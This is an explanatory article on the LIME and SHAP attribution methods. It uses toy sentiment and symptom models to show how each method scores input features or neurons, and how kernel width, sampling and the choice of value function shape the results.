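# LIME and SHAP: what local attributions measure, and whether they can be applied to neurons inside a model

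## Three questions about a single prediction

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Each takes one input, such as a review, a photograph or a row of a table, and gives every part of it a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. The list of numbers is called an attribution, and the parts are called input features. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Researchers have since given the same kind of score to neurons, the small computing units inside a network, so "attribution" is now used for several different questions.

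### A small network

The textbook definition of a feedforward neural network, as in artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, is a chain of functions:

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)))

Each function in the chain is a layer, which takes a list of numbers and outputs a new list. The last function is the output layer, and the earlier ones are hidden layers. A neuron is one entry in a hidden layer's list. It multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation.

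A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%. A language model computes one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

The user decides which of these numbers to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of one class at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues use the difference between two logits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). After the words "The parents", this is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

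A toy sentiment classifier can carry the rest of the discussion. Its reviews contain at most two words, "not" and "good". Let *not* and *good* each equal 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The single hidden layer has two neurons:

- approval neuron: h₁ = ReLU(*good*)
- negation neuron: h₂ = ReLU(*not* + *good* − 1)
- logit for "this review is positive": 2h₁ − 3h₂

The approval neuron is active whenever "good" occurs, and the negation neuron is active only when "not" and "good" both occur. For the review "not good", both activations are 1, so the logit is 2 − 3 = −1 and the predicted probability of a positive review is 27%. For the review "good", the logit is 2 and the probability is 88%.

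artint.info gives a network with two hidden neurons that computes "if x then y else z". The network is easy to understand with hand-picked weights, where each neuron covers one of the two cases, but training rarely produces weights like these. One training run learned the same function to within 1%, with ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74) as its first neuron, and other runs can end in quite different weights. Since two neurons are already hard to explain from their weights, a network with thousands needs another approach.

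### Local and global explanations

An explanation of the model's verdict on "not good" is local because it covers a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places LIME and SHAP in a line of research on why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network, with the aim of explaining how the model solves a whole class of problems.

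A good explanation of one prediction can be a poor explanation of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that are important overall may not be important for a given input, and vice versa. In the toy classifier, the word "not" turns a positive verdict negative when the review also contains "good". In a review that consists only of "not", the word changes nothing, because the logit is 0 with or without it. The importance of "not" therefore depends on the review.

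Even with the review fixed, three questions remain, and people often run them together:

- (a) How much did each input feature contribute to the output?
- (b) How much did each input feature contribute to one neuron's activation?
- (c) How much did each neuron contribute to the output?

The terminology adds to the confusion. Captum, a software library of interpretability methods, has a separate group of algorithms for each question. Its *Algorithm Descriptions* use "neuron attribution" for (b), though many readers would expect that term to mean (c). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature attribution" for (a) and "component attribution" for (c), where a component is any internal part of the model, from a neuron to a whole layer.

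| Question | What receives scores | What the scores explain | Captum's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | the words "not" and "good" | the logit | primary attribution |
| (b) | the words "not" and "good" | the negation neuron's activation | neuron attribution |
| (c) | the two neurons | the logit | layer attribution |

### From the words to the output

Measuring a word's contribution means comparing the model's actual output with its output without that word, and perhaps without some of the others too. The value function v records the outputs needed for these comparisons. The parts that share the credit are called players, a term from game theory. For any set S of players, v(S) is the model's output when only the players in S are present. The baseline is the value that replaces each absent player. In the toy classifier it is 0, which amounts to deleting the word.

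Two players make four possible sets. The middle column below is the value function for question (a), and the right-hand column is for question (b).

| Words present (S) | Logit | Activation of the negation neuron |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" only | 2 | 0 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0 |
| both | −1 | 1 |

The two words together move the logit from 0 to −1. Adding "good" to an empty review raises the logit by 2, but adding it to "not" lowers the logit by 1. Adding "not" makes no difference to an empty review, but lowers the logit by 3 when "good" is already there. The table gives the model's output for all four reviews, but assigning a single number to each word requires a further rule. LIME fits a linear model to rows like these, while SHAP averages each word's effect over the different orders in which the words could be added. For a review of twenty words, the full table would have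 more than a million rows, so in practice both methods usually work from a sample of them.

The value v(S) can also be the model's accuracy on a test set when only the players in S are present, rather than its output on one input. The same calculation then gives global attributions.

### From the words to a neuron

Question (b) needs no new theory, because the activation of the negation neuron is a function of the words, just as the logit is, with fewer layers in between. Ribeiro and colleagues make no assumptions about the inside of the function they explain. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only require a function that takes altered inputs and returns a number. Either method can therefore use the activation as the output, and its scores have the same strengths and weaknesses for a neuron as for a logit. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation describes the neuron version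 of integrated gradients as the ordinary method applied to the neuron's output. Integrated gradients is a related method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline. Captum also has neuron versions of two SHAP approximations.

One practical condition is that the activation must be a single number. A filter in an image network responds to the same pattern at many places in the image and has an activation for each. A neuron in a language model has one at every token. The user therefore has to choose one position or combine the activations from several, for instance by adding them. In language models that generate text from left to right, words after the chosen position cannot affect the activation. *ADAG* (2026), a system that uses a language model to describe neurons automatically, includes a reminder of this in its prompts.

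The answer to (b) can be very different from the answer to (a). In the right-hand column of the table, the two words have identical roles because neither activates the negation neuron alone, but together they do. Any rule that gives equal credit for identical roles must therefore give "good" half the credit for activating a neuron that lowers the score. In the logit column, the two words' roles differ. For the review "good", the negation neuron's activation is 0 with or without the word, so every attribution score is 0 and the attribution doesn't show what the neuron responds to. An answer to (b) is most informative on inputs where the neuron is active.

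In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) used LIME in this way on the units that feed a network's final linear layer. For each unit, they ran LIME on the inputs that activated it most strongly and collected the high-scoring words in a word cloud. Their models included two versions of the language model BERT that flag toxic comments. The second version's developers had trained it not to treat mentions of religion, nationality or sexual identity as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues first retrained the final layer to rely on only a few units. In the second version, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for units that counted against toxicity.

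That reading could have been an artefact of LIME, so Wong and colleagues tested it on the model itself. Appending "christianity" to toxic sentences lowered their toxicity scores, as expected from the word clouds. In one case the score fell from 0.51 to 0.45, crossing the 0.5 threshold. The sentences they print all started just above that threshold, so even a small drop could change their classification.

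### From the neurons to the output

An answer to (b) leaves open whether the neuron's activation made any difference. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing a component both by what activates it and by what follows from its activation, and *ADAG* has a separate prompt for each half. The second half is question (c), where the neurons themselves become the players. In the toy classifier, with both activations at 1 and a baseline of 0 for a neuron that is absent, the value function is:

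| Neurons present (S) | Logit |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| approval neuron only | 2 |
| negation neuron only | −3 |
| both | −1 |

This looks simpler than the table for the words because the last step of the network is a weighted sum. The approval neuron always adds 2 and the negation neuron always subtracts 3, whether or not the other is present. In a deeper network, with more nonlinear layers between the neurons and the output, the effect of one neuron can depend on the others.

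A neuron's importance cannot be read off its activation. In the toy case, both activations are 1, but the contributions are +2 and −3. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found the same problem in a real sentiment classifier with 256 filters. They switched off the filters one at a time on 100 sentences from movie reviews and measured the change in the score. The correlation between a filter's activation and that change was only 0.19. Almost every filter in this network pushed consistently towards either positive or negative sentiment, but a ReLU activation is never negative, so it cannot show which.

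Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked for negation. Their measure, conductance, tracks how much of an input's contribution to the output passes through a given hidden unit. They found three filters through which "not good" had a large effect in the sentence "this is not good". They then searched about 4,000 sentences for others that relied strongly on the same filters, and found phrases such as "if not memorable" and "barely give a thought", along with some errors. They conclude that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. The top-scoring sentences support a narrower claim, that these filters matter in many sentences with a negating or diminishing phrase. They don't show how often such phrases occur without the filters mattering.

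Question (c) is contested partly because it is unclear what it means for a neuron to be absent. A review with a word deleted is still a review, but setting a neuron to 0 can create a state that no review produces. The −3 in the third row of the table above is calculated correctly, but for such a state, in which the negation neuron is active and the approval neuron is at 0. The negation neuron is active only if "good" occurs, and then the approval neuron is active too.

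Neurons can also be redundant. Wong and colleagues tested a BERT sentiment classifier with its original final layer, which had an accuracy of 91.51%. With only the five units with the largest weights, accuracy fell to 53.10%, close to guessing. With all the units except those five, it was 91.28%. A weight is only part of a unit's contribution to a given prediction, but the result suggests that a model may not depend on the units at the top of a ranking.

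Researchers have nonetheless applied these methods to neurons instead of input features. Zhang and colleagues argue that (a) and (c) are the same problem and differ only in what is scored, and they pair SHAP with a method called Neuron Shapley and LIME with one called COAR. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) treats a layer's activations as the "simplified input features" of SHAP. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which criticizes most explanation methods for stopping at the input, computes Shapley values for neurons, filters and the larger blocks known as experts. Zhang and colleagues are right that the arithmetic carries over, since a value function can be defined over any set of players, but the arithmetic doesn't determine what should replace an absent neuron.

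It also doesn't settle whether single neurons are sensible players. Arora and colleagues grant that the concepts a network uses need not line up with individual neurons, which is why much recent work scores other units. But they report that about 200 neurons in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B account almost entirely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs in a standard set of test sentences.

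## LIME: a linear model fitted around one prediction

LIME removes random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complex one. It only has to approximate the complex model well for inputs close to the original. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

### The algorithm

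Ribeiro and colleagues start by rewriting the input as a list of ones and zeros, which they call its interpretable representation. Each entry stands for one distinct word in a text, or for one superpixel (a patch of adjacent pixels with similar colours) in an image. A 1 means the part is present and a 0 means it is missing, so the original input is a list of ones. To make an altered copy, LIME switches random entries to 0 and converts the list back into a text without those words, or an image with those superpixels greyed out.

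The rule for random removal depends on the type of data. The text version first picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. Removing "good" from a review that contains it ten times deletes all ten (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). The image version removes each superpixel with probability one half. By default, it fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). For tables, the standard code divides each numerical column into ranges. If a row has the value 4 and that value falls in the range from 2 to 7, the score compares values inside that range with values outside it (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019, *bLIMEy*).

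The model then computes its output for every copy, usually the probability of one class. Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy z receives a weight from a formula called the proximity kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as D grows. Only nearly complete copies have any influence when σ is small, but all copies count about equally when it is very large.

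LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for a copy, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output for the same copy written as ones and zeros. The first term is a weighted squared loss, which is small when the two outputs agree on the copies with the largest weights. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. In the paper, Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero coefficients, which keeps the explanation short enough to read.

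Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-LASSO. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. LIME uses Lasso to select K features, then refits their coefficients by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Google's image network Inception took about ten minutes, because the network has to process every altered image.

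Since the surrogate is linear, adding the weights of several words predicts the effect of removing them all. *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and two words from the header, "Host" and "NNTP", had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without both words, the probability should fall to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports a result close to that. The weights also revealed a flaw in the classifier, which relied on header words that have nothing to do with religion.

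### "Not bad"

Adding up coefficients works only if the words act more or less independently, which they don't in the phrase "not bad". Suppose a sentiment model gives the four versions of this phrase the scores in the second column below. The columns after it show the outputs of the best linear surrogate under three kernels. The middle kernel gives a weight of 1 to the full phrase, 0.5 to each one-word version and 0.1 to the empty text.

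| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | Surrogate, very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | +1 | 0 | +0.73 | +1 |
| "not" only | −1 | 0 | −0.47 | −1 |
| "bad" only | −2 | −1 | −1.47 | −2 |
| neither | 0 | −1 | −2.67 | −4 |
| **Coefficient of "not"** | | **+1** | **+2.2** | **+3** |
| **Coefficient of "bad"** | | **0** | **+1.2** | **+2** |

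Each word's effect depends on whether the other word is present. Adding "not" to an empty text lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "bad" raises the score by 3. With equal weights, the coefficient for "not" is the average of the two, +1. The effects of "bad" are −2 and +2, so its coefficient is 0.

The middle kernel averages the same two effects for each word, but gives 80% of the weight to the effect measured with the other word present. The coefficient is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2 for "not" and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 for "bad". As the kernel narrows further, that weight approaches 100%, and the coefficients approach the effects of removing a single word from the full phrase, +3 and +2.

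All three pairs of numbers are correct for the same model and the same phrase. Someone who sees only the first pair might conclude that "bad" is irrelevant, while someone who sees only the last might think that the word raises the score, although on its own it lowers the score by 2. A LIME weight is an average effect over a neighbourhood of altered inputs, and the user chooses that neighbourhood, often by keeping the default settings.

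The surrogate's errors are a warning sign, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits the altered copies alongside the explanation. In this example, the surrogate accounts for only 20% of the variation in the model's scores with equal weights and 68% with the middle kernel. The figure approaches 100% as the kernel narrows, but only because the empty text gets almost no weight. The surrogate with the narrowest kernel gives it a score of −4, when the true score is 0.

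### Choosing the kernel width

A narrow kernel keeps LIME's fit close to the prediction being explained, but it can also reduce every coefficient to zero. *s-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports an example from a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. With a kernel width of 0.1, all the coefficients for one wine were zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

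The zeros arose because almost all the weight fell on the original wine, and a single data point can't show the effect of any feature. The "not bad" calculation avoids this because it has no penalty on the size of the coefficients, so even tiny weights on the one-word versions are enough to determine them. The standard code includes a small penalty. It hardly matters at ordinary widths, but when the altered copies have almost no weight, coefficients of zero give the lowest total of error plus penalty.

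Gaudel and colleagues also show that sampling and weighting are equivalent, because making a copy twice as likely to be drawn has the same effect, on average, as doubling its weight. Their own method drops the kernel and draws copies at a distance comparable to the chosen width, with features only partly faded out. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the model's sensitivity to tiny changes in each feature. The method doesn't work for text, because a word cannot be partly present. For a random forest, it gives coefficients of zero at small widths, because the forest's output changes only in jumps.

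For text, Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Someone who sees only the default result would have no reason to suspect that the sign depends on the width.

### Early tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words behind each prediction were known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, and counted how many of these words appeared in LIME's list of ten. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of them for both types of classifier. A greedy procedure that removes words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often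 doesn't change the prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a simple model. The tests don't check whether the weights have the right size or sign, which the choice of kernel can affect. For these tests, Ribeiro and colleagues also used cross-validation to tune LIME's settings on held-out data, while many users rely on the defaults.

Their best-known study used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky.

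| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, and most of those who had trusted the classifier changed their minds. No comparison group looked again without explanations, so LIME may not account for the whole change. The study also tested LIME on a favourable case, because people can recognize this flaw as soon as they see which part of the image matters.

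The classifier's inputs were activations from an early layer of Inception (the first max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest activation in each small area), not regions of the image. LIME could still score image regions because it treated the early layers of Inception and the classifier as a single function. Covering a region of the photograph changes the activations, which changes the classifier's output. In the same way, LIME can score words when a model represents them as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

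An explanation therefore need not use the same units as the model's computation. Ribeiro and colleagues could have fitted a surrogate to the activations instead, as later researchers did with other components, but the students could not have learned from a list of influential activations that the classifier relied on snow. The choice of units also limits what can be explained. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", no selection of image regions can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

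### What the weights converge to

LIME's weights depend on a random sample, so it helps to know what they would be with an unlimited number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the answer for images. With a very wide kernel, the weight of a region approaches a simple difference:

(average output when the region is present) − (average output when it is missing)

The averages run over all the ways of keeping or removing the other regions. The same formula applies to the "not bad" example with equal weights. The versions with "not" have scores of −1 and +1, which average to 0, and those without it have scores of −2 and 0, which average to −1. The coefficient of "not" is the difference between these averages, +1.

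If the model is linear, the linear fit is exact and the kernel width makes no difference. Each region's weight is then the model's coefficient for each pixel times the difference between that pixel and its replacement, summed over the region. A region that already looks like its replacement gets a weight near zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

LIME gives regions smaller weights when a model requires several of them at once. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel. That is ½ each for two superpixels and ⅛ each for four, even if one of the four contains only a sliver of the shape. The four weights add up to ½, although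 the detector's output is 1. SHAP scores, by contrast, always add up to the difference between the output and its baseline level.

Mardaoui and Garreau obtained similar results for text. One of their test models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to these three words and weights near zero to the rest. The largest weight went to "food", which is enough by itself to make the output 1. For both text and images, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees.

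For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui's theory also predicts that LIME's weight for a region is roughly the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. They averaged the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the path that integrated gradients uses, built a linear approximation of the model from these averages, and applied their exact result for linear models to it.

They tested the prediction by comparing the five highest-scoring regions under each method. They measured overlap as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and small images, and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. For three large networks and more realistic photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five regions. The two methods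 are closely related, but for large networks the scores themselves differed considerably, and the approximation is too rough for one method to replace the other. The connection doesn't hold for a random forest, because its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

The mathematical guarantee of convergence is weak. For text, the number of copies the theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel width. At the default width, this factor is e¹⁶⁰, or more than 10⁶⁹. The bound is clearly pessimistic, since Mardaoui and Garreau found that 5,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted limit for reviews with around 30 distinct words. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that 5,000 are enough for a longer text.

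### Different results from the same input

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Regional Explanations* (2026) cites five studies of LIME's limitations, including the tendency of repeated runs to give different results. It adds that the kernel width is especially hard to tune when there are many features. According to *Green LIME* (2025), two runs can even contradict each other at some kernel widths.

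Researchers usually measure LIME's instability by running it several times on the same input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the image regions in the same order. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes this kind of stability from regularity, the similarity between the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Low regularity is not necessarily caused by LIME, because the model itself may treat two similar inputs differently.

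The simplest remedy for sampling noise is a larger sample, though this requires more runs of the model. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, recommend making the sample as large as possible. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compares text explanations from various sample sizes with those from the default of 5,000 and warns against sizes as small as 500, which some earlier analyses used.

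LIME's explanations of tabular data have an additional source of noise. When LIME converts a range such as "2 to 7" back into a number, it draws that number at random. Sokol and colleagues avoid this step by sampling the numbers first and then assigning them to ranges. They note that only a fixed random seed, which makes the program draw the same sample every time, guarantees identical explanations. A fixed seed doesn't make the explanations more accurate, because every run repeats the same sampling error.

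Nor does agreement between runs show that an explanation is informative. The all-zero explanation of the wine prediction would look perfectly stable.

### The variants

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of attempts to improve the method, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list nearly fifty variants. They sort the problems into five groups:

- locality: the altered copies may not represent the neighbourhood of the input
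- fidelity: the surrogate may not match the model
- interpretability: people may find the explanation hard to use
- stability: repeated runs or small changes may alter the explanation
- efficiency: the calculation may take too long

About twenty of the variants address stability. S-LIME (a different method from Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME) estimates how many copies a stable result requires, and BayLIME can combine the sample with prior knowledge about the features. OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically by balancing stability against fidelity, but a weight is still an average over the neighbourhood it selects.

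Other variants don't use a linear surrogate. Anchors, from the developers of LIME, produces if-then rules, such as "if the review contains 'not bad', the prediction is positive". Such a rule can capture the combined effect of the two words, which is lost when each word gets a separate weight. The rule also specifies which inputs it applies to, whereas someone reading a list of weights has to guess how far from the original input they hold. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of anchors was more precise than linear LIME on two standard datasets when both covered the same share of cases.

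It is hard to tell whether the newer variants solve the problems they target. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. There is no standard set of tests, so researchers can choose measures that favor their own method. Work on the basic difficulties continues. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, replaces the straight-line fit with a flexible curve and reports a closer match to the model than LIME or LEMON, another variant.

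## SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley values

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory as a way for several players to divide what they have earned together. SHAP treats the input features as the players. The amount they divide is the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output when every feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that used Shapley values to explain models, and add faster ways to estimate the values and an argument that LIME and several other methods should use them too.

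### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the value changes when they arrive. The credit depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival.

In the toy classifier, the two words of the review "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" is added first, it raises the logit from 0 to 2, and "not" then lowers it by 3. If "not" is added first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the logit by 1. Averaging each word's effect over the two orders gives +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not", which add up to the logit of −1.

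*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 18 together, 1 and 3 earn 21, 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The three players can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | **Average** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
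| Gain from player 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 | **5.33** |
| Gain from player 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 9 | **8.33** |
| Gain from player 3 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | **11.33** |

A player's gain depends only on who came before, not on the order in which they came. The average over orders is therefore also a weighted sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain player i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i. The players in S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. For player 1, the weights are 2/6 for the empty set, 1/6 each for player 2 and player 3 alone, and 2/6 for both. The weighted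 sum is (2 × 7 + 7 + 7 + 2 × 2)/6 = 5.33, as in the table.

### The axioms

Shapley's argument for this rule is that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- efficiency: the shares add up to the total
- symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every set get the same share
- null player: a player who never makes a difference gets nothing
- linearity: adding two games together adds up each player's shares

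Linearity matters for models that combine other models, such as random forests.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves uniqueness by starting with unanimity games, whose value is 1 if everyone in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null players, so they get nothing. Those inside it get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency makes each share 1 divided by the size of the group. Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its shares too.

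The proof also shows that when an effect requires several features at once, Shapley values divide it equally among them. For a detector that needs four image regions at once, each region has a Shapley value of ¼, compared with about ⅛ for LIME with a wide kernel.

Equal shares can hide large differences in how sensitive the output is to each feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. If the two features are 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5, although adding 1 to the smaller feature would change the output a hundred times as much as adding 1 to the larger one.

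Lundberg and Lee state the axioms differently, following a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young:

- local accuracy: the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output
- missingness: a feature missing from the original input gets a score of zero
- consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's gain rises or stays the same for every set, the feature's score doesn't fall

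Lundberg and Lee omitted symmetry because they believed it follows from consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, show that it doesn't. Their counterexamples use a single fixed order of arrival instead of averaging over all orders. Van Batenburg's model outputs 1 when either of two features is present alone and 3 when both are present. If feature 2 always arrives first, it gets a score of 1 and feature 1 gets 2. This rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives different scores to two features with identical roles.

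The theorem holds once symmetry is restored as a condition, and van Batenburg gives a full proof. He also corrects the weights in the formula Lundberg and Lee print with their theorem. In one of his examples, their formula gives shares that add up to 1 instead of 2.

### The sickness score

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with people's intuitions using a model that scores how sick a patient is. The score is 5 with a fever or a cough alone, but only 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, whichever is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3. Each symptom's Shapley value averages these two contributions, ½(5) + ½(2 − 5) = 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

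An ordinary linear fit that weights the four cases equally also gives each symptom a coefficient of 1, but its intercept is 2, while SHAP's is 0.

| Symptoms | Model's score | Sum of SHAP scores | Equal-weight linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| fever only | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| cough only | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The linear fit predicts 4 for the patient being explained, whose actual score is 2, so it breaks local accuracy. SHAP is exact for this patient and for one with no symptoms, but is off by 4 in each of the other two cases. Its total squared error is 32, compared with 16 for the linear fit. Local accuracy therefore concerns only the prediction being explained and the baseline. Removing the cough would raise the patient's score from 2 to 5, so the cough's SHAP score of +1 does not measure the effect of removing it.

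The coefficients of an equal-weight fit are called Banzhaf values, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing*. A Banzhaf value is a player's average gain when every set counts equally. With two players it equals the Shapley value, but with three or more the two can differ. In the three-player game above, the Banzhaf values are 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75, which add up to 26.25, more than the 25 that the players earned. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates these values by solving the regression on a sample of sets.

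In the study, 30 people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk divided the sickness score between the two symptoms. Another 52 divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The best result determined the size of the prize. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each task with the scores from each method. They report much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks.

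The sickness task is a weak test of the Shapley formula, because any rule that treats the symptoms alike and divides up the whole score must give each of them 1. The prize task is a stronger test, because an equal split would give each man $1.67, while the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first man and nothing if he arrives after him, for an average of $2.

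A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper objected that the examples favoured SHAP, and described a case where human intuition might differ from SHAP. A filter in an image network outputs zero unless part of the image matches its pattern well enough. If the image is white noise and the output is zero, a person might give every pixel a score of zero. SHAP might instead give positive scores to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest.

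The study therefore shows that people sometimes divide credit as SHAP does when they know exactly how a simple model works. It doesn't test whether SHAP scores help people understand a model they don't already know.

### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that, for a given value function, only one attribution satisfies the axioms. It doesn't determine which value function to use, and Lundberg and Lee state their theorem for a given way of removing features.

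In the sickness example, an absent symptom meant that the patient didn't have it. It could instead mean that the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has it. Suppose that half of all patients have a fever, half have a cough, and the two occur independently. When both symptoms are unknown, the average score is 3. When the doctor knows that the patient has one symptom but doesn't know about the other, the average is 3.5. For a patient known to have both, the score is still 2.

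| | Value with neither symptom | Value with one | Value with both | Score for each symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent means "doesn't have it" | 0 | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| Absent means "unknown" | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom for their own value function, although they have opposite signs for the same model and patient. The axioms therefore can't justify the choice of value function, but once it is fixed, the uniqueness theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi find that published methods use many value functions, with very different results, but they go too far in concluding that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They defend one choice, a fixed baseline value for each absent feature, with a separate theorem that requires additional axioms.

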